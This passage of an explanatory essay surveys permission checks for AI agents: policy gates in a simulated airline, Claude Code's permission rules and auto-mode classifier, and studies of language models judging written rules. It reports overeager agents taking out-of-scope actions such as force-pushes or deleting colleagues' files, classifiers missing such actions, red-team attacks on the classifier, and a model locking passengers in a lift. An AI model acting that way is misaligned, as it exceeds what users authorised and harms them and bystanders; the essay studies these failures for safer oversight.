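- In a simulated shop, the tools already refused forbidden changes, so the gates mostly repeated their work. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop within the range of chance, and the researchers blame most of it on a bug that blocked corrected attempts.
- On a general test of tool use, the gate never blocked anything in 200 tasks, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Most mistakes there were calls in the wrong order, and the tools usually reported an error when a call was bad.

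Palumbo and colleagues also saw little change in the shop, from 86.3% to 87.4%. When a developer controls the tool, building the rule into it is the better solution.

The airline study didn't test whether a firm reminder of the rules in the agent's instructions would have worked as well as the gates. Some of the gain may also come from the reasons the gates gave, which amount to hints. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. When the researchers tried five gates together, removing any of the other four raised the success rate, even the gate on passenger numbers. All nine of that gate's blocks were correct, but a gate can stop a forbidden change and still leave the agent unable to finish the job.

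Success rates can also hide violations. In 17 of the shop trials run without FORGE, agents looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still got full marks, because the benchmark's scoring was based mainly on the final state of the database.

### Why "fare class" holds firm

The cancellation gate never blocked a call by mistake, and no rule about vehicles, nudity or friendly greetings comes close to that record. It probably did better because of the kind of term it uses, not because the people who wrote it were unusually careful. The same people wrote the baggage gate, and nearly all of its blocks were mistakes.

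A ticket is "basic economy" because the airline sold it as that and recorded the class in a field with a few permitted values. People can disagree about whether an object is a vehicle, but a passenger can't turn up with a ticket that is nearly basic economy. In that respect the term is closer to "natural number" than to "gold". The airline's records also settle when a ticket was booked and whether a flight was cancelled. The council's register settles which objects in the park are memorials, but somebody first had to decide whether a jeep was one, whereas the airline sets a ticket's class when it creates the ticket.

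Some terms in the airline's policy can't be checked against the database. In the version that Palumbo and colleagues translated into logic, a customer may cancel if the ticket is in business class, if the booking is less than 24 hours old, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer has insurance and a covered reason, such as illness or bad weather. The database contains everything needed to check these conditions except the reason, which comes only from the customer. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a customer who booked by accident claims a change of plans, hoping for a better answer. The consent requirement is even looser. The customer must say "yes" before a change, but the "yes" can come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and can be about a different reservation.

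Even a rule based on "fare class" can fail. A clerk may have entered the wrong class, or the record may be out of date. If the airline buys a competitor that sells a fare with free changes but no luggage, somebody has to decide which existing class it belongs to. This is the same kind of question as what counts as a vehicle, but a person settles it once instead of it arising at every tool call. A clear rule can also work against its purpose. For example, it might deny a refund to a customer whose husband has died, when any manager would give her one.

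Someone can also change the record in order to satisfy the rule. Under the policy as Palumbo and colleagues describe it, a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket and may cancel a business ticket. So she could apparently upgrade, cancel a minute later and ask for a full refund. Each step would be within the rules and each record would be accurate, much as in Mrs Gregory's case. The airline may not mind, but its rule on compensation for delays does guard against this trick by counting business class only if the customer had it before she changed the booking.

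### Logic rules and a language model with the same facts

If the accuracy of a check depends mostly on good records, the kind of program that applies the rules may matter less. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested this in *ToolGuardian* by giving the same facts to a set of logic rules, a hand-written program and gpt-oss-120b, a language model anyone can download. The facts covered what each tool can do, what it had done in trial runs and what the current task permits. Each checker had to allow or block 20 sequences of one or more actions. In one sequence, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project page on an outside service. Each tool is harmless alone, but together they can carry private records out of the company.

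| Method | Correct decisions out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Logic rules | 20 |
| Hand-written program | 20 |
| Language model with the full rules | 20 |
| Hand-written program without rules about combinations | 16 |
| Language model without the explicit rules | 15 |

The language model did as well as the logic version when its instructions included the same rules. Without the rules, it still had all the facts but wrongly blocked four sequences and wrongly allowed one. Ravindran and Deochake didn't remove rules from the logic version, which presumably would also have failed without them. The model's task was also easier than that of most language models that judge agents, because it read structured lists of facts rather than a conversation in which someone might try to persuade it.

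They also tested whether the three methods could pick out eight malicious tools from a set of 16. Each malicious tool was an altered copy of a real one and still did the real one's job. With descriptions, a log of basic operations and the observed effects of trial runs, each method classified 88% of the tools correctly. Adding an analysis of the source code lowered this to 81% for the logic rules and the language model, and to 69% for the hand-written program. The source code revealed that some honest tools could run other programs or capture the screen, and the rules treated these abilities as signs of malice. An honest tool for controlling a computer needs them as much as a malicious one does, so having them doesn't show what the tool's makers intend.

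Ravindran and Deochake designed the 20 sequences and the rules together, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, as they acknowledge. The scores show that the rules do what Ravindran and Deochake intended on cases they had in mind. They write that the rules are "not a proof that the policy is complete" and warn that, although logic rules always give the same answer to the same facts, that answer can still be wrong because of a bad rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact.

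Proof can help with part of this. *Tether* (2026), which presents another policy language, describes writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone. Its own test policy has 24 rules, plus numerous allowlists and exempted paths. The policy's writer can state something that must never happen, and a language model then tries either to prove that the rules prevent it or to find a sequence of permitted actions that leads to it. A separate program checks each proof, so the model's mistakes aren't accepted as proofs. This can catch rules that are each sensible but together leave a gap. The writer still has to think of what must never happen, and an airline that had never considered that a customer might upgrade a ticket in order to cancel it wouldn't ask for a proof covering that case.

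## Claude Code's permission lists and the classifier behind them

The shell, a coding agent's most powerful tool, takes a single line of text that can start any program on the computer. Unlike an airline's booking tools, it has no labelled arguments. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules that check shell commands by matching their text, and since March 2026 a language model can decide the cases that the rules leave open.

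### Matching the text of a command

A permission rule in Claude Code names a tool and can add a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(npm test)` names the shell tool, Bash, and one exact command, which runs a project's tests. An asterisk stands for any text, so `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that lists a project's history in git, the usual program for tracking versions of code. `Bash(git *)` covers everything git can do, including discarding work.

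Users can put each rule on a deny, ask or allow list. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks the lists in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Someone who denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands to Amazon's cloud service, can't then allow `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. The user therefore can't make the kind of exception the town council could make by writing "no vehicles except memorials".

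Small differences in a rule's text change what it matches. `Bash(ls *)` requires a space after `ls`, so it doesn't match `lsof`, a different program, while `Bash(ls*)` matches both. A rule that allows web requests to addresses starting with `http://github.com/` doesn't match the same address with `https`. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". It also says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

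Better patterns would fix some of these mismatches, but no pattern can handle a command whose effect depends on the project it runs in. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out a project's old build files and builds it again. The steps that `make` carries out are listed in each project's Makefile, so the command might delete only files that the next build will recreate in one project, but delete the source code and the project's history in another. A check that reads only the command gets the same input both times, so it has to give the same answer and will be wrong in one of the projects.

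Interpreters are the extreme case because they run other programs. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start any other command, so a rule that allows `python` followed by anything allows all of that, although it looks like permission for one program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A check could read the program as well as the command. That would catch a good deal, but it has a mathematical limit. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem covers what a program does, not how it is written, so a check can easily find the word "delete" in a program but can't always decide whether the program will delete the photos folder.

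The proof is short. Suppose somebody had a checker that was always right about whether a program deletes the photos. Take any program P and write a new program Q:

Q = simulate P without letting it touch any files, then delete the photos

Q deletes the photos only if P finishes. We could therefore find out whether P ever finishes by checking Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

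The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about most of the programs people actually run. It can also be strict and refuse every program it can't show to be safe, which keeps out all dangerous programs but also blocks many harmless ones. Claude Code is strict in this way about commands that only read information. It normally runs a fixed set of them, such as `ls`, without asking, but it asks about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

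Another approach is to limit what a program can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. If the photos folder isn't available inside the sandbox, a program running there can't delete it, so nobody has to predict whether it will. Anthropic says that its engineers have put the most effort into this kind of containment, and that any defence based on probabilities will sometimes miss.

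A check can also run the program and look at the result. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns everything a program might ever do, and a single run with a time limit always ends. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that works this way. It saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a language model a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the snapshot otherwise.

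The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run would also destroy a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Information given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
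| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects from the code prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it left the model so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmless twins. Observing the effects removed nearly all of those needless blocks. But Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it switches off the network, and a single run shows only what the command did that time.

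### Rules that allow almost everything

These techniques don't help users who have told the software to stop checking. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it runs most shell commands, and the user can often choose "don't ask again", which saves an allow rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. That includes 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad in practice.

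Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about half of rule writers did, which is 24% of all users. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

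The likely reason is approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They may read a plan more carefully than one of many shell commands, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

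Many users also want prohibitions that a pattern can't express. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the file where developers write instructions for Claude Code in ordinary English. A language model picked out 870 security rules from these files. Only 4% to 16% had a matching control built into Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit. "Never run npm publish" can become a deny rule, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" can't, because no command pattern can identify a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, and developers get no indication that a control could enforce only the first. Yan's search found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, so the percentages describe only the rules it found.

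### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most permission prompts. In auto mode, explicit rules decide some actions and a learned classifier decides the rest. Anthropic tuned it mainly for agents that misunderstand what an action will affect, and for overeager agents, which try to help but go beyond what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

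In the March design, an action went through these steps:

1. Claude Code immediately ran tools on a fixed allowlist, such as those for reading and searching files, because they can't change anything. It also followed the user's own narrow allow rules, but set aside broad ones, such as a rule for all of Python, because they would have kept the riskiest commands away from the classifier.
2. It allowed edits to files inside the project without review, since users can inspect and undo them with version control.
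3. It sent everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is itself a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

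The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it supplied only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than in the standard setup, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool results, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

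A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its own employees, on real overeager actions, and on invented attempts to send private data out.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
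| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions the first flagged. It released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions the first stage had caught. The trade is probably worthwhile. If 20 of every 10,000 actions were harmful, as in the invented example at the start, the full classifier would stop about 17 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Around 29% of its blocks would be correct, compared with 7.4% for the rule in that example.

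The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it is based on nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder or easier for the classifier to catch.

### "Clean up the PR"

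Anthropic found that in most of the misses the classifier had correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. But it had misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later on. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

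The difficult term in these cases is "authorised", not "dangerous". Like "vehicle", it has clear cases, such as a user who types "force-push this branch". But the doubtful cases differ from what Waismann meant by open texture, because the user who wanted the pull request cleaned up could probably have said at once, if asked, whether that included a force-push. A better definition of "clean up" wouldn't help, because the missing fact is what this particular user wanted. Sometimes there is no such fact, because the user hadn't thought about it.

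Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine work, such as cleaning up old files, in which the goal was clear but the exact targets or the risks were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the request's intended scope. One reason was that the classifier never received edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that they made their requests ambiguous on purpose, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

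In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests on newer software and added two competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
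| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Their decisions on these requests were hard to distinguish from random blocking.

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a certain range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approves. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 likewise broke rules that did not appear in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned.

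Whether the checkers were wrong in these cases is debatable, because the rule about ownership existed only in the researchers' answer key and a real user might have wanted all the files gone. A fairer criticism is that the checkers approved a deletion when somebody should have asked the user first.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the requests for a reasoned decision, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Giving the checkers more information about the files and jobs involved, such as who owned them, didn't reduce the overall miss rate either. A checker can't use the fact that a file belongs to a colleague unless it has also been told whether colleagues' files are off limits.

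Adding one sentence that limited what the agent could do worked much better. In a file clean-up, for example, the sentence permitted the agent to delete only files in the development environment that were owned by alex and belonged to the login component. The researchers gave the checkers the same recorded actions with and without such a sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope approved, original request | Out-of-scope approved, with the sentence | Authorised blocked, original request | Authorised blocked, with the sentence |
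| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents started the tasks afresh with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found the same effect in reverse in *Overeager Coding Agents*. When they removed the statement of what the user had authorised, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Vague instructions seem to make agents guess rather than stop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested three coding agents on underspecified tasks, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

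The sentence that fixed the classifier is an explicit rule, with conditions on environment, owner and component that a program could look up. Yang and colleagues took these conditions from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would have to anticipate what the agent might touch, and users who could do that reliably would have written better requests in the first place.

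Some errors remained even with the sentence. In one run, Codex rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and then approved 16 of them, mostly because it considered the damage small or reversible. Checkers also struggled with commands that contained only a job number. In a separate test with several models, checkers that had the sentence but no tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results protects the classifier from hostile text, but in cases like these it also keeps the classifier from seeing the fact that would show whether the action is in scope.

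### Testing people against the classifier

The human reviewer that auto mode replaces is also unreliable. In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they had been hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

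| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

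This is strong evidence that approving prompts all day is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about careful review, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and none of their own files were at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier was already good at recognising danger in March, so the comparison doesn't test whether it has become better at telling what a user authorised. The comparison also includes no harmless commands, so it can't show how often the classifier blocks them needlessly.

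Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

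### Hard denials and facts about the environment

According to Anthropic's March launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier might allow a risky action because the user's intent is ambiguous or because the classifier has too little information about the environment. Later changes address both problems.

Auto mode now has hard denials, which block certain actions whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outsiders, and organisations can add their own. A user who wants to take a blocked action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denials avoid the need to decide whether the user authorised an action in the cases where a wrong decision would do the most damage, but they also block the occasional transfer that a user did want.

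Users can still lift most other blocks, but only by being specific. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the message has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. These conditions bring "authorised" closer to a rule, although a language model still decides whether the message was specific enough. Sometimes an action will be blocked even though the agent understood the user correctly, but the user only has to send another message.

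The classifier also gets more facts. Before a command that could throw away unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code now checks for such changes and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also had the classifier check whether code is going to a public or a private repository, since a command that is routine for a private repository can leak code if the repository is public. Like the airline's booking records, these facts let a check consider more than the words of the command, but they don't cover everything a command might do. When Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code with Caper, which reports the effects it observes, harmful outcomes on a broad set of tasks fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. They used an OpenAI model as the judge in both cases, so the result is better evidence of the value of the extra information than of how well Anthropic's own classifier works.

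Anthropic also paid outside specialists to attack the classifier and strengthened it in response. Afterward, it missed 7% of their attacks, down from 12%.

The list of blocked actions has grown from more than twenty rules in March to more than forty kinds of action in Anthropic's documentation by November. One of the newer entries handles the scratch file from the beginning quite well. It bars the agent from clearing out a shared temporary directory with a wildcard, which could destroy other programs' files, but doesn't stop it from deleting a specific file by name. Anthropic has also loosened some rules. In March, auto mode blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. It now allows this by default but still checks what the changes contain.

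Users can add a prohibition by stating it in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier has to find that message each time, and the message may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule. The rule stays in place, but it matches only the text of a command, whereas the classifier can recognise a push however the agent writes it.

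Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the next week. By November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and Claude Sonnet 5 was normally the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

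## Language models as judges of written rules

A program that tests conditions can't work out whether moving a file to the trash counts as deleting it. A language model can read the rule "never delete files outside the project folder" and judge whether a proposed action breaks it, which is roughly what happens in Claude Code's auto mode. This avoids the problem with explicit checks only if models interpret the same rule in the same way and respond sensibly when applying it literally would give a bad result.

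### Reading the policy now or training on it beforehand

Developers can give a model a policy in two ways. In the first, called policy-as-prompt, the software sends the model the written policy along with whatever it has to judge. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains the appeal for content moderators, who can change the policy by editing its text instead of labelling new examples. OpenAI made two downloadable models for this purpose, and the description page for the larger one, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, tells users to "bring your own policy".

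OpenAI tests its gpt-oss-safeguard models by supplying several policies at once and, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, counts an answer as correct only if it is right about every policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts the larger model's score at 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5. A model can score this low and still be right about each policy most of the time. For example, if there were ten policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right 46.3% of the time.

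The second way is to use the policy before the model is deployed. For its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content in ordinary English. A language model then writes many examples of both, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them to screen what users send and what Claude answers. In a test Anthropic published in early 2025, attempts to get forbidden information out of Claude succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

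These figures don't show that a classifier trained on a policy does better than a model that reads it, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's classifiers cover a few narrow subjects, such as chemical weapons, while OpenAI's models have to apply whatever policy they receive. But according to TechInformed, OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. OpenAI recommends using a light filter first and calling the slower model only for selected cases.

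Under both methods, a model decides the unclear cases. With policy-as-prompt, the model decides each case as it comes up, and its answer can change with the layout of the prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the method is too unstable to use alone. With a trained classifier, the model that writes the training examples decides many unclear cases in advance, possibly without anyone noticing. If the constitution banned vehicles, that model would probably write thousands of examples about cars and none about a powered frame strapped to a man's legs.

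Researchers have built similar judges for agents. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) reads a numbered list of rules and a record of what an agent did, then names the rules the agent broke. It was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so its accuracy on a single benchmark doesn't reliably predict how it would do with a new policy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) matches actions to a tree of policies that operators can edit. It was right on 93.7% of 7,033 cases and took 58 milliseconds on average, about as long as Uchibeke's rule checks.

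A check with 93.7% accuracy could still block many harmless actions. Suppose it misjudges 6.3% of harmful actions and the same share of harmless ones. In the earlier example with 20 harmful actions among 10,000, it would stop about 19 of them and block about 630 harmless ones, so only 3% of its blocks would be correct.

A model that reads policies also can't make up for a missing one. *RePolicy* (2026) presents a judge that picks the relevant policy from a library of 30, with 358 clauses in total. The paper warns that the judge's decisions depend on those policies being complete and correct, and advises against relying on the judge alone when the stakes are high.

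### Five models and fifty-six principles

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A Princeton-led team asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary lift under Asimov's laws. A passenger told GPT-4 that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in.

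In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) also measured how often models disagree about such principles. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, reworded each as a rule about a chatbot's response, and asked five downloadable models whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied.

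For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in over 85%. Each model is more reliable than these figures suggest, because a single differing answer is enough to prevent agreement. If each model independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in half of all conversations. To reach 85%, each would have to give it about a third of the time, which is still poor.

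The first remedy comes from the canons of interpretation that judges use. The researchers wrote 12 instructions on how to read a rule, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the purpose, a contrast similar to Hart and Fuller's disagreement over the park. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though less so for some rules. The researchers then tested each instruction on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, giving all five models the same instruction each time. Most instructions helped with some rules, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

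The second remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or agency might. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged responses under each wording 12 times, once with each instruction. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings agree and 1 when they split six to six. An average of 0.41 could mean that in every conversation one reading of the 12 differed from the others, or that the readings split evenly in 41% of conversations and all agreed in the rest.

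| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
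| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The gains are large, and they held up on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had set aside. But the first three revisions turn a duty into a ban, which probably explains much of the improvement. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, while a relaxed reader would say the rule doesn't apply. The recipe complies with the revised rule on any reading. So does a response that describes torture without disapproving of it, which whoever wrote the original rule might not have wanted.

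Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each revision in the table a majority saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, He and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended. A town could get near-perfect agreement by banning "anything with wheels" from its park, but the ban would also keep out prams and wheelchairs.

The five models are old now, and newer ones may agree more often. They also judged chat responses instead of an agent's actions. Still, anyone writing a policy can easily have several models apply it, see where they disagree, and rewrite those parts before an agent depends on them.

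### A car accident and 61 judges

The Princeton study had no answer key, so it could measure agreement but not correctness. An experiment by legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann has one. They gave 61 US federal judges an invented case in which Beatrice Parker is badly hurt while a friend is driving her. Under Nebraska law she is entitled to $750,000 for pain and similar losses, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

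Some judges sat in Wyoming, whose rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, whose standard favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether Parker or the driver was more likeable, which made eight versions of the case.

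In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same documents and ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Among older models, GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people lived, so it was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. Anyone who tested it only in South Dakota, under the standard, would have seen a perfect score and wrongly concluded that it was applying the standard. GPT-5 passed both tests, so its answers must have depended on which law it was supposed to apply.

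The judges' mistakes were unevenly spread. The table shows how often they followed the law, averaged across versions with a likeable plaintiff and versions with a likeable defendant.

| | Law required the cap | Law required full damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming (rule) | 67% | 88% |
| South Dakota (standard) | 26% | 65% |

The judges were most reluctant to follow the law when doing so would have cost Parker $500,000, and the standard gave them more discretion to avoid that result. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted to do justice. The materials described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. There were only about eight judges for each version, so the pattern could partly be due to chance.

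Whether the judges were wrong depends on the state. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury, and says only that the shared home state is "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the rental car and the hospital treatment were all there. This is a respectable use of the standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it was an error. If they are right, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows that it always agreed with the researchers, and some of the judges' low scores reflect disagreement with the researchers rather than legal error.

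Wyoming's rule leaves no such room. Nobody disputed where the accident happened, so a judge who chose the other state's law under that rule either made a mistake or decided not to follow it. The fairest comparison with GPT-5 is the average over the four Wyoming versions, where the judges followed the law 77% of the time and GPT-5 followed it 100% of the time. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

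GPT-5's consistency is useful for a rule check because a developer wants a clear rule applied the same way 100 times out of 100, regardless of who is more likeable. But a model that never departs from a rule will also apply it when the result is unjust, so it is as overinclusive as a program. The waiter who lets in the guide dog departs from the rule to avoid an unjust result, as some of the Wyoming judges may have done.

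In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. GPT-4o was swayed by precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant, while the opposite was true of the judges. Prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a judge didn't work. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that this apparent weakness in human judges "is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

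GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students who had decided the same appeal. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Law students are probably unsuitable as judges of last resort, but a careful one might do very well as the first check on an agent's file deletions, as long as someone more senior decided the difficult cases.

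Posner and Saran's models had every relevant document and did not need to infer what anyone wanted. The checkers in coding agents often lack the fact that would settle the case, such as whether "clean up" included a colleague's files. This difference may explain why models can be perfect in the first setting and barely better than chance in the second.

### Predicting what ordinary people think

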